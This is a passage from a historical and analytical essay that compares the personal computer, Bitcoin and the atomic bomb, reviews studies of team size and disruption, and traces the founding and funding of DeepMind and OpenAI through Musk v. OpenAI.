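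The founders' commitments have fared differently depending on whether the software enforces them:

| Commitment | In the protocol? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| At most 21 million coins | Yes | It still holds |
| No central issuer | Yes | It still holds |
| Anyone can check the whole record | Yes | It still holds, though few users bother |
| No trusted middlemen | Optional | Many owners rely on exchanges and funds |
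| Mining on ordinary computers | No | Specialized companies took over |
| Privacy | Only partly | The record is public, and most large exchanges check customers' identities |

In 2017, more than 50 companies, supported by miners who controlled over 80% of the network's computing power, agreed to double the size of the protocol's blocks so that it could handle more payments. Many users refused to run the new software, and the companies dropped the plan that November. Users could still change the rules, even the limit on coins, by adopting a different program, but wealthy institutions could not impose a change on people who didn't want it. These institutions still became the middlemen without changing the protocol, because customers came to them voluntarily.

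### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. If an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms would be splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave this way.

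Leo Szilard applied for patents on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. In 1936 he assigned the crucial one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, after the War Office had seen no reason for secrecy. He wanted to test the elements systematically but found little support, and in December 1938, discouraged, he wrote to the Admiralty that it need not keep the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin, and he hurriedly withdrew his letter.

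Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a fellow inventor to rent some radium. In March 1939, he and Walter Zinn used it at Columbia University to show that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. This meant a chain reaction was probably possible, and a private loan had been enough to fund the experiment.

Szilard had already been trying to keep such results from Germany. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, to suggest that physicists hold back their findings. The French group published in March anyway. Szilard's friends then formally proposed that journals record the date they received a paper, to protect researchers' credit, but delay printing it. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work.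 They also believed in open publication, doubted that every laboratory would comply, and did not want to lose a scientific race.

In April they published an estimate that each split atom released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German army about the possibility of a powerful new explosive. German physicists could have done the experiment themselves, so it is hard to blame the French alone. But Szilard had no way to stop any group from publishing, and each had reason to fear that another would.

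Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun and an American committee got the journals to cooperate. One withheld result showed that very pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many, which made a reactor much easier to build. German physicists measured less pure graphite, judged it unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

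In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely written. In it he warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and asked for contact between the government and the physicists. Roosevelt set up a committee, which granted $6,000 for graphite and uranium. That was three times what Szilard had borrowed privately, but still far too little. The large effort began only after British scientists argued in a 1941 report that a bomb could be built in time to be used in the war, so the letter did less to start it than people often suppose.

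The first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, took about 400 tons of graphite and uranium and an estimated $2.7 million. By the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project, the Army's atomic bomb program, had cost about $2 billion. It employed around 125,000 people at its height. More than four fifths of the money went to factories in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the explosive material, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs. At least with the methods known then, better physics could not have removed the need for the factories.

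Szilard worked on the Chicago reactor but had very little influence over the Army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, distrusted Szilard so much that he wanted to have him interned as an enemy alien. Szilard gave up the rights to his inventions for roughly $15,000. He had wanted the bomb because of Germany, and in July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he organized a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed. Groves held the petition back, and it never reached Truman.

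The petition might well have failed even if Truman had read it, because the scientists disagreed. In a poll of 150 at the Chicago laboratory that month, the most popular choice, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The physicists had more success after the war, when Szilard and others helped to defeat a bill that they thought would give the Army too much power over atomic energy. They won that argument as lobbyists before Congress, whereas inside the project they had been employees.

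### The costs side by side

The sums below are in dollars of the time.

| | Personal computer | Bitcoin | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | Altair: a $65,000 loan (1974). Apple-1: a $5,000 loan, supplier credit and the founders' belongings (1976) | An ordinary computer and about 18 months of one person's work (2009) | $2,000 to rent radium (1939) |
| Next step | Apple II: $250,000 (1977) | Almost nothing for the founder | $6,000 for materials (1940), then about $2.7 million for a reactor (1942) |
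| Scaling up | Apple: about $3 million for its 1978 plan, and over $100 million raised in 1980 | Billions, spread among miners | About $2 billion (by 1945) |
| Who paid for the next step | A private investor | Miners, in return for coins | The US government |

Markkula's investment was 50 times Apple's first loan. The first reactor cost 1,350 times as much as Szilard's radium, and the whole bomb project cost a million times as much. Szilard's experiment also provided only evidence that a chain reaction could work. The first machine that produced one needed government money, so enthusiasts lost control of the bomb at an earlier stage than they had with the airplane.

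The three cases suggest that a group can keep the lead as long as it can pay for the next step itself, get its users to pay, or find investors who will leave it in charge. They also suggest that when only a state can pay, the state decides what the technology is for.

But these costs leave out what others had already spent. The hobbyists did not pay to develop the microprocessor. Nakamoto used the internet, which grew out of military research, and a hash function that the US National Security Agency had designed. Developing those first would have cost far more than one person could afford. Szilard could not get pure uranium-235 or plutonium ready-made, because no industry had a reason to produce them. A small group's chances therefore depend more on whether it can get the expensive parts ready-made than on how advanced its technology is.

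### Where the pattern fails

A cheap next step does not protect any particular group, because competitors can afford it too. Low costs kept the hobbyists' technology alive, but most of their companies disappeared. MITS sold itself to a larger company in 1977. Gary Kildall's company, Digital Research, had the most widely used operating system for small computers, but IBM chose a near copy of it from Microsoft. The outcome depended on trust and ambition rather than on the cost of developing an operating system. IBM's negotiator trusted Microsoft and found Digital Research standoffish, and Kildall cared less about winning the market than Microsoft's Bill Gates did.

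Some steps also depend more on permission or cooperation than on money. DigiCash had investors and a working system, but it could not make banks adopt that system. Bitcoin avoided this obstacle because it worked without banks.

As with Langley's airplane, money did not guarantee an institution's success. Digital Equipment Corporation made the small laboratory computers that many hobbyists admired and tried to imitate, so it seemed much better placed than IBM to sell them a personal computer. *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026) attributes Digital's failure largely to the misjudgments of its founder and chief executive, Ken Olsen. Belief in a project still mattered even when only states could pay for it. Germany could afford a weapons program as large as the V-2, but in 1942 its army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research.

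The cost could be too high even for a state. Britain was convinced earlier than the United States that an atomic bomb was practical, and set up its own program, Tube Alloys, in 1941. It could not spare the labor and materials for the factories during the war, so in 1943 it joined the American project as the junior partner. Much like a small group with a good idea, Britain had supplied some of the crucial physics, but the United States took the lead because it could pay for the factories.

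SpaceX is a different kind of exception, because its founder stayed in charge by keeping ownership of what NASA's money helped to build. Szilard had tried to keep control through patents, but his only buyer was a wartime government that could also have detained him.

Finally, the cost of a step can change while people wait. In 1968, Gray's members could not build a useful home computer with the money an amateur was likely to have. Seven years later, a kit cost less than they had spent on their failed attempts. Costs can also rise out of reach, as they have for training the leading AI systems. *From ACS to Altair* argues that the personal computer was the last advanced hardware to come from hobbyists, because later devices have usually needed new chips that only large companies can afford to develop. A reader of that history suggested the LED flashlight as a later example of such hardware,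 since its makers started in basements and garages, though they bought their LEDs.

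## What large samples say about small teams and established firms

Famous cases such as the Wright brothers and Bitcoin are a poor guide to what usually happens, so several researchers have studied large samples instead. They looked mainly at the number of authors on a paper and the size and history of the firm that first sold a product. None of them counted visionary groups, because no large database records who believed in what.

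### The disruption index

The best-known large-sample study is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which Wu, Wang and Evans published in *Nature* in 2019. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), used more than 50 million, most of them papers.

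The three researchers wanted to separate two kinds of influential work. After some papers appear, people stop citing what came before. Other papers make the earlier work more important. To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups:

- **A** cite the paper but none of its references.
- **B** cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
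- **C** cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

disruption index = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

The index runs from −1, for a paper that later authors always cite together with its sources, to +1, for a paper that completely replaces them in later citations. A famous physics article on self-organized criticality scores high because most later authors cite it without its sources.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own work gained recognition later.

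Part of the effect might arise because small teams attract different people or suit different subjects. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, allowing for subject matter, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* reports their view that some questions, such as those behind the Large Hadron Collider, need a single huge collaboration, and they did not conclude that funders should abandon large teams.

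### A longer reference list lowers the score

The index also depends on how many references a paper has. A hypothetical paper for which A is 10, B is 5 and C is 20 scores (10 − 5) ÷ 35 = 0.14, so it looks mildly disruptive. Now suppose the paper had also cited some well-known works, with nothing else changed. Three of the ten papers in group A cite one of the added works, so they move to group B. Another 40 papers cite the added works but not this paper, so they join group C. The score becomes (7 − 8) ÷ 75 = −0.01. The paper now looks as if it developed earlier work, though the research is identical and the same 15 papers cite it.

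At the other extreme, a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because B and C are both zero. Some of these papers are editorials, and others have incomplete records.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, used a natural experiment to test how longer reference lists affect disruption scores. In 2011 the journal PNAS began to offer authors a longer, online-only format. Articles in this format had 39% more references on average, but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

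Petersen and colleagues then analyzed 7.8 million articles, adjusting for references and citations. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 shrank to 0.09 standard deviations, with the larger teams slightly ahead. If scores followed a bell curve, a paper by 25 authors would outscore a paper by two about 52.5% of the time. The original effect had looked large partly because Wu and colleagues plotted ranks instead of scores. Most papers score very near zero, so a tiny change in score can greatly change a paper's rank.

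In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), Wu and two co-authors attributed the new result to timing. Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years after publication, which they argued is too soon for many small-team papers. Using the same statistical model, Wu and the co-authors also found that large teams scored higher on disruption after five years, but that small teams scored higher once the period was longer than about ten.

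### Huang and Xie's reversal

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the original finding was backwards. They used 47.1 million papers from OpenAlex, a free research database, keeping only those from before 2020 with at least five references and one citation. The standard index gave the familiar result that scores fall as teams grow. But larger teams also cite more papers, and the average score drops steeply as reference lists lengthen, falling below zero at about 11 references and reaching its lowest point at about 30. When they shuffled the citations at random, which destroyed any real pattern of disruption, about 85% of this drop remained.

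They next deleted references at random from papers with two or more authors until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers, and then recalculated the scores. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or for thirty, so timing can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

This reversal is less decisive than it looks. Suppose a team's paper has 40 references, one of which is the discovery it extends. If only 10 references are kept, that one has a one-in-four chance of being among them. Without it, most of the evidence that the paper developed someone else's idea disappears, while single-author papers lose no references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors a paper has, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof of what team size causes.

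Their main result therefore comes from a new measure, the one-reference disruption index. For each reference, they calculate the score as if it were the paper's only one, then average the results. An extra reference adds one more score to the average instead of enlarging groups B and C.

Huang and Xie tested both indexes on six sets of papers that experts had identified as breakthroughs. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary paper, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

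| Breakthrough papers | Number | Standard index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

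By the new measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, though a caption in the appendix gives the rise as only 0.019. Average disruption increases with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The standard deviation between papers is about 0.15, so even with a rise of 0.06, team size is a weak predictor of how disruptive a particular paper is.

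Huang and Xie also found that Nobel Prize papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. Six people are still a small group, and a few giant collaborations could account for much of the gap, since a single paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average of 468 papers by about two.

The two authors acknowledge several limits to their analysis. Experts may honor a paper for its importance rather than its disruptiveness. The databases have gaps, and the new score still tends to rise with the number of references, though no longer mechanically. Large teams may also have better equipment or choose different topics, so adding people to a team might not make its work more disruptive.

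A more important limit for judging the odds of success is that Huang and Xie left out papers that nobody has cited. These make up 39% of single-author papers but only 14.5% of those with ten or more authors. The averages therefore cover only cited papers, which is a form of survivorship bias.

### The reply, and what it means for patents and software

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), objecting that the one-reference index makes nearly every important paper look disruptive. Their main example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms when certain gases get extremely cold. Another team had just produced it in rubidium, and the paper reported producing it in sodium, with a far larger sample. This work helped to win a Nobel Prize, but it extended the rubidium discovery rather than replacing it.

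The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper alone, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two earlier papers on ways of trapping atoms. Its overall score is −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the one-reference index, because the latter gives the rubidium discovery no more weight than a minor technique.

The problem is general. A one-reference score is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the new work also cite that reference. If 1,000 papers cite a discovery, a reference with fewer than 500 citations can't produce a negative score. Most papers have a few famous references and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones raise the average score. Of 511 Nobel papers that Lin and colleagues examined, 107 had negative scores on the standard index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one.

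This also weakens the test on breakthroughs. Lin and colleagues found that the standard index identifies Nobel papers better if one ignores the minus signs. In their sample, its figure rises from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the one-reference index. Much, but not all, of the new measure's advantage therefore comes from recognizing importance of either kind. Huang and Xie also defined a version that gives more weight to heavily cited references, which might address this problem, but their published results use equal weights.

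Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40), without deleting any. Papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. That supports half of the original claim, but it does not show that large teams disrupt less, because a group can produce more than its share of both developing and disruptive papers. In Lin and colleagues' data, Nobel papers are overrepresented in both categories.

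Huang and Xie make a strong case that the standard index is unreliable for comparing teams with different citation habits. Their case that large teams are more disruptive is weaker, because both of their methods can miss the main discovery a paper builds on.

They limit their conclusion to scientific papers. A long list of citations would distort a patent's score in the same way, but they did not repeat the analysis for patents or software. Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, used no citation data. They looked for papers whose titles were the first to use a scientific term, and for patents that were the first in a new technical category. In 88 million papers and almost 7 million patents, larger teams were less likely to be first, although pairs of authors did better than single authors. But the correlations were only −0.002 for papers and −0.03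 for patents. Even for patents, team size accounts for about a tenth of 1% of the variation.

The evidence on software is thin. Wu and colleagues started with nearly 16 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only 26,900 were in the network they used to calculate disruption. Of these, 69% had the maximum score of 1, which a project gets automatically if it has no recorded sources.

### Which firms introduced radical products

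Testing whether newcomers or established companies lead requires counting firms rather than authors, as Chandy and Tellis did in *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000). They defined a radical innovation as a product that uses a substantially different core technology and gives customers substantially greater benefits than earlier products. The innovator was the first firm to sell it, and an incumbent was a firm that already sold the previous kind of product.

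They began with 49 types of household and office goods that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They used histories of these goods to list 93 important innovations since 1850. They found reliable information on 64, and three experts rated 53 of those as radical. The work took four years and drew on more than 250 books.

| Share of radical innovations | Before the Second World War | After it |
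|---|---|---|
| From incumbents | 27% | 74% |
| From firms with more than 2,500 employees | 17% | 74% |

By these percentages, incumbents introduced 8 of 30 earlier innovations and 17 of 23 later ones. The samples are small enough that reclassifying four of the later products would cut the incumbents' share from 74% to 57%. Still, the change is too large to dismiss, and it counts against the view that the replacement effect usually stops established firms from innovating.

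Chandy and Tellis suggest that large firms became better at imitating small ones. After World War II, many of them split into autonomous divisions that sometimes competed with each other. Seiko, an established maker of mechanical watches, introduced the first quartz watch in 1969 after two of its divisions worked on rival designs. Modern products may also have become too complex for firms without their own laboratories, though MITS still introduced the desktop computer with chips bought from other companies.

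Large firms never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the years for which Chandy and Tellis had figures, yet they introduced 42% of the radical innovations in the whole sample. A typical large firm was therefore far more likely to introduce one than a typical small firm. This comparison somewhat overstates large firms' advantage, because each has thousands of employees and most small manufacturers never try to invent anything radical. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* reports that J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul also found incumbents more likely than smaller firms to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed.

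The sample is biased against visionary groups because Chandy and Tellis credited each innovation to whoever first sold it as a product, often well after the first working demonstration. Chester Carlson, for example, invented the dry copier and built a crude prototype, but Kodak and other large companies turned it down. Battelle, a nonprofit research institute, then developed it with $120,000 from the US Army Signal Corps and smaller sums from Haloid, a medium-sized maker of photographic copiers. Haloid brought the copier to market and later renamed itself Xerox. Chandy and Tellis therefore count the copier as an incumbent's innovation, and Carlson does not appear in their data.

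The sample also leaves out failed products and covers only consumer and office goods. It provides good evidence that established firms have often brought radical products to market since World War II, but little evidence about who had the ideas.

### When a research field outgrows its founders

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied an earlier stage in ten academic fields that each aimed to build a particular technology. They asked when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and people without relying on a particular small group. At about that point, a field no longer needs its visionary group. For each year of a field's history, they recorded which of 29 conditions held, such as whether a prototype existed or a prestigious scientist supported the work.

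Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits took five years and lab-grown meat took 63. The two that were still not self-sustaining by 2020 were atomically precise manufacturing (the original vision of nanotechnology, in which machines would build things molecule by molecule) and a program to reverse the damage of aging. One had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

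Both unsuccessful fields had received funds from sources willing to risk failure for a decade or more, so money did not distinguish them from the successful ones. All eight successful fields had an early prototype and no serious opposition from mainstream scientists when they became self-sustaining, whereas the two unsuccessful fields had opposition and no prototype. A prototype would matter if a demonstration can convince institutions that do not share the founders' faith, as Bayes' rule suggests. But an extremely ambitious goal could also explain both the missing prototype and the opposition.

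In the successful fields, people with a personal interest in the subject seem to have started theoretical work early, typically at least 25 years before the field could sustain itself. In a few cases, one or two people kept a field going. Ned Seeman worked on building structures out of DNA for about 20 years before many other groups joined in, and two scientists spent about a decade solving the safety problem that had stalled RNA vaccines.

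Snodin noticed that these persistent individuals were most important in the less ambitious fields. In the most ambitious ones, AI, fusion power and quantum computing, military or strategic interests were involved near the beginning. That early involvement resembles the history of the atomic bomb more than that of spaceflight, where the enthusiasts came first.

Ten fields can support only tentative conclusions. The researchers usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each, and the same person decided both which conditions held and when the field became self-sustaining. They also chose fields they had heard of, and knew the two failures partly through communities interested in futuristic technology, so they would probably have missed an obscure field that died after five years.

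### Why team size is a poor stand-in

Team size does not reliably distinguish visionary groups from established institutions. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes, which made governments take quantum computing seriously. He was the sole author, but he worked at the research laboratories of AT&T, a giant telephone company. Seiko's divisions and the dozen engineers who designed the IBM PC were also part of large companies. The German rocket society, by contrast, was a visionary group of enthusiasts with about 1,000 members in 1930.

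In *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), a study of more than 14 million papers, Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue that disruption depends more on how team members work together than on how many there are.

None of these measures shows how committed a team was to its idea. An author count can't distinguish two people who have believed in an idea for ten years from two who wrote a paper because one of them needed a publication to finish a degree. Citations also can't show whether an ordinary funder would have supported the work at the time, which is what separates a visionary group from a small conventional one.

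One result in the 2017 version of Wu and colleagues' study bears more directly on the distinction between small visionary groups and established institutions. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Perhaps independence from institutions matters more than size. Grant committees may prefer safe proposals, or researchers may feel bound to do what they promised. But the citation data ended in 2014, so these papers had at most six years to attract citations. By Wu's later argument, that is too short a time to judge small teams.

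## Who built the leading AI systems

A lawsuit has made public emails in which OpenAI's founders argued about their aims and how to pay for them. These emails are evidence of what the founders believed, which a count of authors can't show.

Broadly, enthusiasts revived the goal of building AGI, universities and Google developed most of the methods, Nvidia made the chips, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied much of the money. Armies ended up owning the rockets that enthusiasts had dreamed of, but some AI enthusiasts still run the companies they founded. Investors value one of these companies at about $1.5 trillion.

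### An embarrassing goal

Before any of these companies existed, universities were working on AI, often with American military money. They began in the 1950s, but early promises of human-level machines were not met, and by the 2000s most researchers kept to narrow tasks such as recognizing speech. Scientists who talked about AGI risked being seen as cranks.

People outside the profession sustained interest in the goal. In the 1990s the Extropians, a Californian movement that hoped technology would free people from aging and other human limits, held parties in Palo Alto to discuss these ideas. Robin Hanson, who later debated Yudkowsky, attended some of them. *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition* reprints a passage from Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman in which Hanson recalls that the guests thought of themselves as "people who were seeing where the future was going to be".

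By the late 2000s believers also had a conference, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity was their name for the time when AI would begin to improve itself faster than humans could follow. Peter Thiel funded the conference. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former game designer, came from London to speak at it. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis stalled in his first sentence before he could bring himself to say "AGI". He had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel.

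Hassabis was starting DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. The year before, he had told the Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to arrive.

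Thiel also liked the investment because it was unfashionable. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same history, reports that he stopped funding DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who worried about the dangers of AI, invested after the first round. The post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* overstated his role, and he later corrected it, saying his fund's stake was about 1%.

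In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $600 million. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and didn't need to sell. The LessWrong post describes uncomfortable limits on its funding and a founder who disliked spending time raising money. Both could be true, since cash that was sufficient in 2014 would not have lasted long. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, about 140 times what it had raised at the start.

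Hassabis tried to take Google's money without giving up control. Anonymous sources told Hodson about a contract that would put any AGI under the control of an Ethics Board, on which all three DeepMind founders sat. But Google still owned DeepMind. The founders negotiated for more independence for years without getting it, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, with Hassabis in charge.

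### What universities, Nvidia and Google supplied

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections adjust as the program processes examples. Geoffrey Hinton and a few other academics worked on them through decades when most of their colleagues thought the approach had failed. They were as convinced as anyone at the Singularity Summit, but they also had university posts and public grants. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet.

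They trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Nvidia had not foreseen this use, and it turned Hinton down when he asked for a free card in 2009. Like the hobbyists who used the microprocessor, they relied on an expensive component whose development other customers had already paid for. Nvidia later designed chips specifically for AI, and the largest developers now spend billions on them.

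Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Earlier networks mostly read a text one word after another. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so the work can be split across many chips, and adding more chips improves the results a great deal. Google published the method, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

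In January 2018, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, emailed Elon Musk a list of the eight advances of recent years that he thought specialists admired most. Graduate students had made three of them, researchers at Nvidia, Facebook and Google had made another three, and DeepMind had made two. None came from OpenAI, though he counted its program for playing the video game Dota as one of the period's two major demonstrations. He left out the transformer, an important idea that had been made public seven months earlier.

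### The OpenAI emails

OpenAI released some of these emails to defend itself, and others came out through the court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. They are a selection, and some are partly redacted, but they date from years before the lawsuit.

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he proposed starting with seven to ten people. He also proposed a board of five, which he hoped would include himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious.

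Google's purchase of DeepMind helped provoke the founding of OpenAI, another group of believers in artificial general intelligence. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk thought that would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together is roughly a seventh of the announced amount.

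Salaries give some idea of how strongly the researchers believed in the project. OpenAI offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after its launch because it feared DeepMind would try to hire them away. Wojciech Zaremba, a member of that team, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook but joined OpenAI for less than a quarter of that in salary, plus some start-up shares.

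### The cost of scale

In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people. He wrote that massive computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". Sixteen months later he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly".

Earlier, laboratories could not easily link many graphics chips (GPUs), so buying more let them run more experiments at once but not larger ones. A university with a few machines could therefore keep up with Google. By 2017, engineers could use hundreds of chips to run a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

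OpenAI had 55 people and 600 GPUs in July 2017. Sutskever thought Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 for OpenAI, which would cost up to $18 million to buy and run over the next year. Donors could afford that, but he expected spending to grow exponentially. An $18 million budget that tripled every year would pass $1 billion after four years. OpenAI's leaders say they realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year.

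They considered several ways to get it:

| Source | What it offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | About $135 million in total, and perhaps $100 million more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit | Far too little |
| Musk | Money for a new company that he would control | The other founders refused |
| A cryptocurrency | Sales of a new coin to the public | Musk opposed it, and they dropped the idea |
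| Tesla | A budget of $1 billion at once, rising quickly | The staff did not want to work there |
| Microsoft | $1 billion in 2019, and much more later | They accepted |

Altman mentioned the possible extra $100 million in conversation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* connects it with the charity Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's leader apparently disliked the move towards a for-profit company.

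### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. In a message published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), one of Musk's associates reported that Musk insisted on 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

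On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They weren't sure they trusted Altman either, and asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motive. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Another investor, Reid Hoffman, covered the salaries.

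A group that wanted only money would probably have accepted Musk's offer. Brockman and Sutskever had been willing to give up shares and make themselves easy to fire, but they refused to let one person own AGI, even at the risk of losing their best-known backer.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, believing that only Tesla could raise enough money. Brockman had told him a few weeks earlier that the people they were talking to had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". On December 26 that year, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

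Musk's 0% forecast applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change dramatically, and they did. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that capped its investors' profits and answered to the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested that July. Musk was right about how much money OpenAI would need, but he was wrong to think that only Tesla would provide it.

OpenAI's founders also made mistakes about timing. In July 2017, Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved and AI would prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming contests. None of this had happened by 2020. AI has since proved such theorems and won such contests, so he foresaw much of what was coming but expected it several years too soon, a likely mistake for people who start before everyone else.

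### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves, and he asked for $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk resented losing the fight for control.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury deliberated for two hours and found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his suit. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The court also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped in the alleged betrayal. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

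*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) points out that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

The emails contain evidence for both sides of that question. Musk supported a for-profit company in 2017 and had an aide register one, so he is unlikely to have objected to the legal form alone. But in January 2018 Brockman told him that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant trying their best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm 14 months later, and Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

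In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote privately that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk agreed. OpenAI's founders had planned for secrecy themselves before any large investor arrived, whereas the German Army forced it on its rocket enthusiasts.

### Anthropic

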